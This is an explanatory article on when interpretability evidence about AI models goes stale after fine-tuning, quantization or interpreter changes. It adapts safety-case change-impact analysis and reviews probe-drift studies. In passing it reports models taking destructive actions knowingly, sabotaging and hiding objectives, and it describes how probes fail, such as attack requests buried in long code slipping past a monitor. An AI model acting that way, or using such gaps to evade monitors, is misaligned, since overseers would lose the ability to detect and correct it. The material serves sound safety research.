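# When interpretability evidence about an AI model goes out of date: model updates and interpreter changes

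## Automated interpretability evidence and what it depends on

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Automated interpretability does much of this work with small classifiers or other language models, which turn a model's internal numbers into statements a person can read and test. Developers now cite such statements in their published safety documents. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them.

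Demand for this sort of evidence is growing. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning internally, so people who read only outputs and written reasoning may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

Each interpretability finding comes from one version of a model and one version of a tool, and developers replace both often. After a replacement, nobody has yet shown that the finding still holds. Engineers in other industries have the same problem with safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They use change-impact analysis to identify the claims and evidence that a change calls into question.

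### What the tools read and what they report

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is one saved version of those weights. To process text, a model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers for each token at each layer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes these vectors, called activations, as the numbers in the middle, between the words that go in and the words that come out. Changing the weights changes the activations that the same sentence produces, so a tool fitted to one checkpoint may be inaccurate on the next.

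The subject model is the model under examination. An interpreter is any tool or model that turns the subject model's internals into a finding.

The simplest interpreter is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. To build one, researchers run labelled texts through the subject model, save the activations from one layer, and fit a vector of weights w that separates the two classes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks sent to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their plainest probe averages a score over the n tokens of a prompt:

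f = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

Here xⱼ is the activation at token j. The probe flags the prompt when σ(f + b) > τ, where b is a learned constant, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is a decision threshold that the developer chooses. The finding is a yes or no answer to whether the prompt asks for help with an attack. Probes can also target vaguer properties. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect deceptive responses. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and passed 90% on the reasoning versions of those models.

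A probe can detect only what someone chose to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Its full set of features is called a feature dictionary. The features have no names, so a language model called the explainer reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a description. Another language model, the judge, then scores the description, for instance by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

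Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a dictionary of 2.1 million features to study how training OpenAI's GPT-4o on narrow bad data, such as wrong advice about car maintenance, made it malicious on unrelated questions. They ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen after the training. They then steered with the top thousand, adding each feature's direction to the model's activations to see whether it caused misbehaviour. They called the strongest feature "toxic persona" after reading the passages that activated it most themselves and having the model o3 describe them. Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the retrained versions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found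 related features in four open-weight models.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the user writes a question containing placeholder tokens, and the software adds the subject model's activations, rescaled to fit, at those positions. In one test on models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Karvonen and colleagues train each oracle on a base model's activations and then apply it to fine-tuned variants, so even a new oracle may be used on a checkpoint it was not trained on.

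The last kind of interpreter is the auditing agent, a language model that investigates a subject model over many steps by chatting with it and often by using the tools above. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that its subject recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this in conversation. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that received a list of active SAE features with labels such as "AI governance and oversight" and inferred from them that the subject had a hidden habit of pushing back against AI regulation. Without the list, the agent never found the habit in models trained the same way.

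### How the subject model changes

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example answers, changing its weights so that similar answers become more likely. Wang and colleagues' bad-advice datasets each had about 6,000 examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment this way, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers.

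Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it: W′ = W + BA. Together, B and A are called an adapter. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) used adapters of rank 16, so B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. A developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it into W.

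Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another model, or of the same model under different instructions. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to sabotage its developer's work, deleted the instructions from the resulting transcripts, and fine-tuned a model on what remained. The trained model then sabotaged without being asked.

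Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, such as 8 or 4 bits each, so that the model uses fewer computing resources to run. It involves no further training, and the aim is to leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Developers also train adapters on top of quantized models, a method called QLoRA.

The largest change is a newly trained model. Duan defines an update as a change that preserves the architecture and tokenizer, so layer 12 before the update still corresponds to layer 12 after it. A new model may have more layers or longer activation vectors, in which case the old probe cannot run on it.

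### A finding as a claim with five parts

"The probe detects cyberattack requests" is an incomplete claim. A complete one names the subject checkpoint, the interpreter version, the input data, the procedure and the decision threshold. Filled in for the plain averaging probe of Kramár and colleagues, the claim is that it misses about 14% of attack requests and wrongly flags about 8% of harmless conversations about security, under these conditions:

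| Part | In this example |
|---|---|
| Subject checkpoint | Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the team tested it |
| Interpreter version | A linear probe on a middle layer, averaging over tokens |
| Input data | Short attack prompts labelled by experts; synthetic multi-turn conversations |
| Procedure | Train from 100 random starts, keep the one that does best on validation data |
| Decision threshold | The τ with the lowest weighted error on validation data |

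Input data has the largest effect here. When the team placed attack requests inside long stretches of code, the same probe at the same threshold missed 99% of them, probably because averaging dilutes the signal from a few suspicious tokens among many harmless ones.

Even a small change to the interpreter can matter. Kramár and colleagues also tried a linear probe that was trained the same way but combined the token scores differently, by taking the highest value of a running average. It missed under 2% of the attacks hidden in long prompts but flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations, so the earlier claim about false alarms would have been badly wrong for this probe.

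Picking the best of the random starts lowered the team's error measure only slightly, so procedure made little difference to this probe. It matters far more for other interpreters. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variance in how well deception probes perform. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied the scores that judges give to SAE feature descriptions. For one common score on a small model, the random draw of example passages accounted for 59% of the variance. On that score, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, even though the subject model had not changed.

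The evidence on the effect of a new checkpoint comes from other models. Duan used two open-weight models to test frozen probes, which are trained on one checkpoint and applied unchanged to another. The measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). AUC fell by 0.05 or more in about 43% of the test combinations after LoRA fine-tuning and in roughly 1–3% after quantization.

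The threshold τ is easy to overlook because AUC doesn't depend on it. If an update adds the same constant to every score, the ranking of the examples and the AUC stay the same, but a monitor with a fixed τ flags a different set of prompts. Choosing τ also involves a value judgement about how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2. A developer more worried about missed attacks would pick a lower τ and report a different miss rate from the same scores.

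### Stale, false and weak evidence

Evidence is stale when the conditions it depends on are no longer known to hold. A stale finding may still be true, but people aren't entitled to conclude that it is without checking. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models in a sample of cases, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The models still encoded the same properties, but the activations that carry them had moved away from the direction the old probe reads, which is known as representation drift. The original finding, that these properties can be read from the activations, was still true, but nobody had grounds to keep citing it until Duan checked. By this definition, evidence also goes stale after quantization, although a check will usually show that it still holds.

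Interpretability evidence can be false from the start, even if it is not out of date. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. Early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the team used the descriptions to trace this to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. But some descriptions contain inventions that did not come from a model update and that a more recent audit would not fix: given a text about a historical dynasty, they may name a king whom the text never mentions.

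Other evidence is weak from the start. Treutlein and colleagues tested their automated auditing agent on three models trained to sabotage and two benign ones. Working alone, the agent identified one of the three sabotaging models. It scored individual transcripts correctly almost every time, but it lost the signs of sabotage when it summarised about 2,100 transcripts per model. If that agent had reported no sabotage, the report would have deserved little trust even when new. Repeating the test on each new checkpoint would keep the report current without making it more reliable.

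### Re-running an audit and re-validating an interpreter

Re-running an audit means testing the new checkpoint for the same thing as before, such as a hidden goal. Re-validation means checking that an existing interpreter still measures what it did before, which requires cases with known answers. Treutlein and colleagues ran a validation of this kind. They knew which of their five models were saboteurs, and a human auditor working with the agent classified all five correctly within two hours. Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 models with known hidden behaviours for the same purpose. For a probe or a judge, the examiner may need only an anchor set, which is a fixed set of items with known answers that the examiner re-scores over time to detect changes in the interpreter.

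After an update, a developer needs to re-validate the audit tool, because it may have stopped working, and re-run the audit, because validation alone reveals nothing about the new model. Validation results also depend on which models are used. Sheshadri and colleagues found hidden behaviours much easier to uncover in models that had learned them from synthetic documents than in models that had learned them from example transcripts, so success on the first group is poor evidence of success on the second.

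### Findings of presence and findings of absence

When a model changes, findings of absence, such as "no hidden goal was found", go out of date faster than findings of presence, such as "this feature tracks deception". A finding of absence means that a search found nothing, and an update can add behaviour that was not there to be found. A finding of presence identifies something that other people can test, for example by steering with the feature, as Wang and colleagues did.

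Even on the day of the audit, the strength of an absence finding depends on how reliably the search detects what it is looking for. Anthropic tested its investigator agent on a model trained to keep a goal secret. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and many agents with pooled findings found it 42% of the time. If an auditor initially gives a similar model a 50% chance of having a hidden goal, and the agents never raise a false alarm, the probability of a hidden goal after one agent finds nothing is 0.87 / (0.87 + 1), or about 47%. After the pooled search finds nothing, it is 0.58 / (0.58 + 1), or about 37%. The true detection rates could be lower, because Anthropic developed the agents on the same auditing game it used to test them.

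## How safety engineers trace the effect of a change through a safety case

A safety case for a reactor or an aircraft may stay in use for decades, while the design, the regulations and the operators' habits all change. Kelly and McDermid (1999), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, pointed out that safety standards required operators to keep the case up to date but contained little guidance on how. From the literature and from talks with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, they concluded that people often didn't notice that a change mattered, and when they did, they struggled to trace its effects through long text documents. They proposed drawing the argument as a diagram and following the lines from whatever had changed.

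### Goal Structuring Notation

The diagrams use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which is common in high-risk industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

A goal is a claim the developer wants to establish, such as "the control system is safe". A strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, for instance one for each known hazard. Solutions, at the bottom of the diagram, are references to evidence, such as a test report or a fault tree analysis, which shows how component failures could combine to cause a system failure.

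Context specifies what a claim refers to and where it applies. For example, the claim that an aircraft is safe to operate may hold only within stated limits, and those limits are part of its context. An assumption is a statement that the developer takes as true without supporting it.

Two kinds of arrow connect these elements. "Solved by" arrows run from a goal down to whatever supports it, and "in context of" arrows run sideways from a goal to its context and assumptions. Everything below a goal inherits that goal's context, so a claim about the aircraft's engines holds only within the aircraft's operating limits.

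### From a challenge to a repaired argument

Kelly and McDermid divide maintenance into a damage phase, in which engineers work out what a change affects, and a recovery phase, in which they fix it. One of their examples is a computer system that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond within 5 seconds. A software analysis and tests support the claim that it meets this limit. The analysis gives a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the tests also give a time comfortably under 5 seconds. After the safety case is accepted, someone finds a flaw in the analysis tool.

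The engineers first have to recognise that the safety case faces a challenge. That is easy here, but it often isn't. British trains had a buzzer that warned drivers when they passed a signal at danger, and a safety case might assume that drivers respond to it. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking. The assumption is then false even though nobody has altered the train. Kelly and McDermid therefore want operators to collect data routinely on the running system.

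Next, the engineers find the challenged item in the diagram and put a cross over it. In this example, the item is the solution called "timing analysis results". A challenge always starts at a requirement, a piece of evidence or an item of context, because these parts of a safety case come from outside the argument.

In the third step, the engineer follows the arrows. If a goal, strategy or solution changes, the engineer questions its links to the claims it supports, to the elements that support it, and to its context. If an item of context changes, the engineer questions every goal attached to it and everything below those goals. In the reactor case, the flaw directly affects the timing results, and the effect ripples to the claim of a 2.7-second worst case and then to the claim that the system responds within 5 seconds.

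Engineers first choose how to recover the safety argument. Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the engineers can weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. For the reactor, the engineers could accept a weaker argument that rests on the tests alone, postpone the repair, replace the analysis with something different, or, as Kelly and McDermid prefer, repeat it with a corrected tool. The engineers also need to check their choice for side effects, since a design change that repairs one branch of the argument can undermine evidence in another.

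In the last step, the engineer repairs the safety case, working from the top of the diagram down. If the corrected tool gives a worst case of 2.9 seconds, the engineer keeps the 5-second claim, rewrites the 2.7-second claim and attaches the new results.

This example closely parallels replacing an interpreter, because the tool for examining the reactor changed but the reactor did not. The argument still held because the tests did not depend on the faulty tool and the claims had a wide margin. Kelly and McDermid compare such a margin to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact before it travels further.

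### Why a person makes the final decision

The rules for following arrows identify what a change may affect, which is usually more than it does affect, because they take no account of content. If the corrected tool had given 2.7 seconds again, the engineer would still have questioned every claim above the timing results and found nothing wrong. Kelly and McDermid accept this pessimism deliberately. Their software shows the engineer each possible effect, and the engineer decides which ones to pursue. They recommend recording the reason for every decision that an element is unaffected, because a wrong decision hides all the effects the engineer would have traced through that element.

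*Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, 2015) uses the Ariane 5 rocket to show what happens when developers overlook a part affected by a change. The developers reused navigation software from Ariane 4, apparently assuming that code that had worked on the old rocket would work on the new one. In 1996 a 64-bit number overflowed a 16-bit space in the unchanged software, and the rocket crashed forty seconds after take-off. A developer who reuses an old probe on a new checkpoint takes a similar risk.

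### Recording what evidence depends on

Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that the arrows in GSN don't record how one piece of evidence depends on another. For example, a fault tree may use figures from an earlier study of component failures, yet no arrow connects the two.

Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed giving each solution a version number and an input manifest, which lists everything that went into producing the evidence:

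m = {(a₁, v₁), …, (aₙ, vₙ)}

Here aᵢ is an input and vᵢ is its version. The evidence is out of date if any aᵢ now exists in a version later than vᵢ. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate give the example of a system that estimates the fuel level in heavy vehicles. The manifest for one analysis lists version 1.0 of the software architecture and version 1.5 of the analysis program. When an engineer merges two parts of the software and the architecture becomes version 1.1, an automated search could flag the analysis as suspect. By the same rule, a new version of the analysis program would also trigger a flag. If the developer also records the inputs of each input, the search could find indirect dependencies. The researchers had not yet built or tested such a search.

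Version checks flag trivial and major updates alike. Sensitivity analysis adds an estimate of how much can change before a claim no longer holds. *Using Sensitivity Analysis to Facilitate The Maintenance of Safety Cases* (Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, 2015) applies it to a hypothetical aircraft braking system with two control channels. The probability of losing braking commands must stay below 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per flight and is currently about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which leaves a margin of 3.15 × 10⁻⁵.

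How much of that margin each component can use depends on its role. If the unit that checks the two channels wrongly reports a failure, this is enough to lose the braking commands. Its failure probability can therefore rise only from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A switch stuck on channel 1 does harm only if channel 1 also fails, which has a probability of about 2.17 × 10⁻⁴. The probability of a stuck switch can thus rise by

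3.15 × 10⁻⁵ / 2.17 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.145

before the system exceeds its limit. It is currently 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so the argument tolerates a far worse switch but only a somewhat worse checking unit.

Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat write each of these limits into a safety contract. The contract guarantees the system-level target on the assumptions that only the named failure probability rises, that it stays within its limit, that the failure remains independent of all others, and that the fault tree's logic stays the same. If a change meets these assumptions, engineers only need to update the failure probability; otherwise, they trace the change's effects through the safety argument. In *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat (2018) extended the idea by comparing the thresholds in contracts with data from the system in operation.

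Most maintenance methods are less precise than this. Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, in *Safety Case Maintenance*, reviewed the literature from 2000 to 2020 and found 26 approaches in 65 papers. All but a few flag elements that the change did not invalidate. Fifteen of the approaches find only direct effects, only two quantify the impact of a change, and nine give no guidance on updating the safety case afterwards. Engineers in industry were still maintaining safety cases by hand.

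The review also found no approach that handles a changed assumption about context, so engineers themselves have to check everything that depends on the assumption. This gap is serious for interpretability evidence because the checkpoint that "the model" refers to is an item of context.

### An example: arguing that a model has no hidden objective

Suppose a developer wants to use a model as a coding assistant and argues that it has no hidden objective. A small version of the argument, invented for illustration, has eight nodes:

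| Node | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | The model has no hidden objective that would affect its work as a coding assistant | – |
| Context | "The model" means checkpoint A | Main goal |
| Goal about internals | The model's activations show no sign of a hidden objective | Main goal |
| Assumption | The probe and the feature labels are accurate for this model | Goal about internals |
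| Solution: probe result | A deception probe flags the model's answers no more often than it flags answers known to be honest | Goal about internals |
| Solution: labelled features | No feature whose label suggests a hidden goal is active during the test tasks | Goal about internals |
| Goal about behaviour | An investigation of the model's behaviour finds no hidden objective | Main goal |
| Solution: agent's report | An auditing agent with access to the feature labels questioned the model and found nothing | Goal about behaviour |

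The developer then fine-tunes checkpoint A on the company's own code, producing checkpoint B, and wants to deploy B.

The change first affects the context, where "the model" now means checkpoint B. This context applies to the main goal, so the engineer has to question the whole diagram. Checking the input manifests would lead to the same conclusion, since all three solutions list checkpoint A as an input. So far the engineer knows only that every node is suspect, and still has to judge the nodes one at a time.

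The probe result is still a correct record of checkpoint A, but it isn't evidence about checkpoint B. Running the old probe on B may not provide that evidence, because fine-tuning often shifts the activations that a frozen probe reads.

The engineer therefore needs to test the assumption before relying on any new result. To test the probe, the engineer collects answers from checkpoint B that are known to be honest or deceptive and checks whether the probe can still tell them apart. The engineer needs to test the labels separately, because a feature may respond to something different in checkpoint B. The assumption could hold for the probe and fail for the labels, so the developer would do better to split it into two assumptions, one for each.

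The result from the labelled features has the same problem as the probe result. Fine-tuning may also have given the model a new objective that the dictionary has no feature for, and the search could then miss that objective even if every label is accurate.

The agent's report describes conversations with checkpoint A, so it too is out of date. The report also depends on the feature labels, though the diagram doesn't show this. The agent used the labels to decide what to investigate, so bad labels could have misdirected it. An input manifest that listed the labels would reveal this dependency. The two branches of the argument are therefore less independent than they look, even before the update.

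Two of the three remaining goals, those about internals and behaviour, rest on searches that found nothing, so the developer has to search checkpoint B even if the tools still work. Until then, the main goal is supported only for checkpoint A.

The developer could use any of Kelly and McDermid's three recovery options. It could weaken the main goal, perhaps to the claim that B is no more deceptive than A, although this would also need evidence. It could restrict the context by using B only where a person reviews its code. Or it could re-validate the tools and repeat the searches. If the old probe fails its test and the team trains a new one, the team also has to measure the threshold and false-alarm rate again, because the recorded values are for the old probe.

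In the reactor example, the flaw damaged one branch and the tests in the other still supported the claim. Fine-tuning the subject model damages both branches, so having several kinds of evidence gives little protection. Replacing the explainer would be more like the reactor case, because it would call into question the labels and the agent's report, which relies on them, but not the probe result.

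### Whether the method suits fine-tuned models

Change-impact analysis saves work when most of a system stays the same and engineers can list what depends on the part that changed. Neither condition clearly holds for a language model. Fine-tuning can alter every weight, and no known component contains only the model's objectives. The input manifest can only list the whole checkpoint, so any update flags all the evidence about the model. Safety contracts are also hard to apply, because they assume that one quantity changes while the others stay the same.

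Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that even small changes to the training data can affect a machine learning model in ways that nobody can predict, so current practice calls for a complete new assessment after retraining. The models that turned malicious after training on bad car maintenance advice are an example, because few engineers would have listed answers to unrelated questions as depending on that data. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications run on another company's model, which may change without notice. Aircraft software, by contrast, stays frozen after certification.

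Picardi and colleagues propose limiting the effect of a change by keeping some layers of a network fixed during retraining and reassessing only the parts of the safety case that the retraining affects. For a language model, if fine-tuning changes only the layers after layer 20, a given text produces exactly the same activations at layer 12 as before, and a probe there gives the text the same score. But the updated model may write different text, and a new objective could depend on the later layers, which this probe doesn't read. Picardi and colleagues rely on human judgement to assess the impact of a change, and say they don't yet have a strategy for assuring only part of a retrained model.

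A more promising response is to record dependencies on measured properties instead of on components. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) does this for a factory vehicle that uses machine learning to decide when to brake. The vehicle's safety case treats a false alarm as harmless, assuming that whatever is behind the vehicle keeps far enough back to stop in time. The paper turns this assumption into a formula about distances and braking times and tags it with terms such as "braking distance". When the vehicle moves to a new factory, an engineer can search for the relevant tags and re-evaluate the formula without knowing anything about the network's weights.

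If all the evidence remains valid, the engineer updates the stored values and closes the task, though Cheng and colleagues caution that the argument may have gaps and that repeating some tests may be wise. If some evidence fails, the engineer tries to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. Some changes require a new argument. Cheng and colleagues built only a prototype. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar approach, which traces how a change in the inputs to a pedestrian detector affects its datasets and performance requirements.

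In the coding-assistant example, the developer could replace the vague assumption that the probe is accurate with two measurable conditions. The probe might have to reach an AUC of at least 0.95 on a labelled set of the model's answers and flag no more than 1% of the honest ones. After fine-tuning, the developer tests both conditions on checkpoint B. If they hold, the developer has good grounds to keep using the probe on similar answers, regardless of how many weights have changed.

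Measuring properties deals with the localisation problem for the probe but not for the main goal. Nobody has a measurement that shows whether checkpoint B acquired a hidden objective, so the claim that it has none still needs a new search. The developer also has to choose which properties to measure, and fine-tuning may change one that nobody thought of. Measured properties can therefore reduce the work of re-validating interpreters, but they help much less with findings of absence.

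### Upkeep in safety cases for frontier AI

Most published work on safety cases for the most capable AI models gives little attention to maintaining the safety case. Feakins and colleagues argue that this work concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to deploy, with some monitoring afterwards. In other safety-critical industries, the safety case starts with the design and lasts until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues observe that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests.

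Feakins and colleagues present their own GSN argument about deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' goals. The argument includes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. They say a safety case should be kept up to date but don't give a procedure for tracing a model update through the diagram, so Kelly and McDermid's steps are still the more practical guide for that task.

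An external review found a similar omission in a safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case argues that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers obtain a justified period of validity for any such case. According to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model stays below an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, Google DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will also stay below it.

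The reviewers worry most that this case depends on the model lacking stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a model more useful, so the developer is working to improve capabilities that could invalidate the case. The reviewers want the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

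## Why a frozen probe survives some model updates and fails after others

In the coding-assistant example, the engineer has to find out whether the old probe still works on checkpoint B. The size of the update doesn't predict this well. Some probes stay accurate after a developer retrains a whole model on hundreds of thousands of examples, while others become useless after someone adds a small adapter. This is partly because an activation can move in thousands of directions, and a linear probe responds to only one of them.

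### What a linear probe responds to

A linear probe gives an activation x the score w·x + b and flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold. The dot product w·x depends only on the part of x that lies along w, so if an update moves an activation at right angles to w, the score stays the same however far the activation moves. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 components, so a movement in a random direction typically has only about 1/64 of its length along w.

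Suppose a probe gives harmless prompts an average score of −2 and harmful prompts an average of +2. Within each group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe flags anything above 0. It then flags 97.7% of the harmful prompts and 2.3% of the harmless ones. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, calculates the AUC of such a probe from the distance between the two groups:

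AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With d′ = 4, the AUC is 0.998.

If an update rotates the line between the two averages by 30 degrees around its midpoint, the distance between the averages along w shrinks to 4 × cos 30°, or about 3.46. The rest of the separation is at right angles to w, so it doesn't affect the score. The AUC falls only to 0.993.

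A different update might lower every score by 3. Harmful prompts still outrank harmless ones just as often, so the AUC stays at 0.998. But the average harmful prompt now scores −1, below the threshold, so the probe misses most harmful prompts.

| Update | Average scores | AUC | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 and +2 | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Rotation by 30° | −1.73 and +1.73 | 0.993 | 95.8% | 4.2% |
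| All scores fall by 3 | −5 and −1 | 0.998 | 15.9% | almost none |
| All scores rise by 3 | +1 and +5 | 0.998 | almost all | 84.1% |

A developer who looked only at AUC would be slightly worried by the rotation but would miss both shifts. Once someone notices a shift, it is easy to fix by moving the threshold by 3. Real updates can rotate and shift activations at once, and can also change how widely the scores spread.

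### Routine updates to two small chat models

Duan froze probes on two open-weight chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and tested them against twelve updates. Five were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA adapters, one trained on general instructions, one on safe behaviour and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more were the same adapters merged into the weights, and the last was a QLoRA version of the safety adapter.

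The probes covered four monitoring tasks. The harmfulness monitor detects harmful requests, and the privacy monitor detects personal information. The high-stakes monitor separates high-stakes from low-stakes situations in text generated from templates. The refusal-compliance monitor separates unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Duan put each prompt in the format the chat model expects and read the activation at the last token at six layers. For every combination of model, task and layer, Duan trained five probes on different subsamples of the data.

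The design had 2,880 cells, each a test of one probe on one updated model. Duan completed only 2,520 because Gemma had no public checkpoints for three of the quantization methods. Before the full run, Duan set two definitions of damage. A big drop is a fall in AUC of at least 0.05. An operational failure is an AUC below 0.70 after the update, regardless of the probe's starting AUC. Probes counted only if their starting AUC was at least 0.75.

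| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, adapter kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, adapter merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
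| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

According to Duan, quantization methods are designed to preserve the model's outputs, which mostly preserves its activations too, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. Separate and merged adapters damaged almost exactly the same cells, so the damage comes from the change in weights rather than from how the developer serves the adapter.

These percentages are less precise than they look, because all 2,520 cells come from 21 updated models, six of which are merged copies of six others. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to be credible despite this, and it holds in both models and wherever the threshold for a big drop is set between 0.03 and 0.07. The higher rate for QLoRA is less certain. Duan used QLoRA only for a safety adapter, while the LoRA figures average over three adapters, so the training data may explain some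 of the difference.

The monitors differed as sharply as the updates:

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates include the quantized models, where almost nothing went wrong. After fine-tuning alone, Duan's counts imply that at least 82% of the privacy cells had a big drop and about 43% failed outright. For refusal-compliance, at most 12% had a big drop.

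Duan suggests two reasons why the privacy monitor is so fragile. First, it detects a narrow surface detail, such as a phone number, and the model may encode such details in directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs. Second, two of the seven fine-tuning updates retrained the model on this kind of text. The second reason can't fully explain the fragility, because in a follow-up with three of the updates, the AUC of privacy probes fell by 0.13 to 0.15 under each one, including those aimed at safety.

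Differences in starting AUC are another possible explanation. The monitors rank in the same order by starting AUC as by stability, as the formula above predicts. A 40-degree rotation would lower the privacy monitor's AUC of 0.848 by about 0.06, which is a big drop, but would lower the refusal-compliance monitor's AUC of 0.993 by only 0.02, which is barely noticeable. Four monitors are too few to confirm this, but a developer should probably expect an update to lower a mediocre probe's AUC more than an excellent one's.

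Duan trained new probes in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, which suggests that fine-tuning had mostly moved the information without erasing it. Mapping the new activations back towards the old ones, without any labels, also restored the old probes' performance. Three independently trained safety adapters had similar effects, so the damage was not specific to one training run.

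### Distillation and instruction tuning

Tsatsos tested much heavier updates and found almost no damage. The study started with four base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained as assistants. It tested two successors of each, the original developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger model, R1.

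Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For instance, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, while its unsafe counterpart is about killing a person. Tsatsos tested each probe only on types of prompt it had not been trained on, so it couldn't succeed by memorising phrases. Tsatsos also measured how far the safety direction, which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, had rotated in each successor model.

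| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: change | Distilled: rotation | Chat model: change | Chat model: rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
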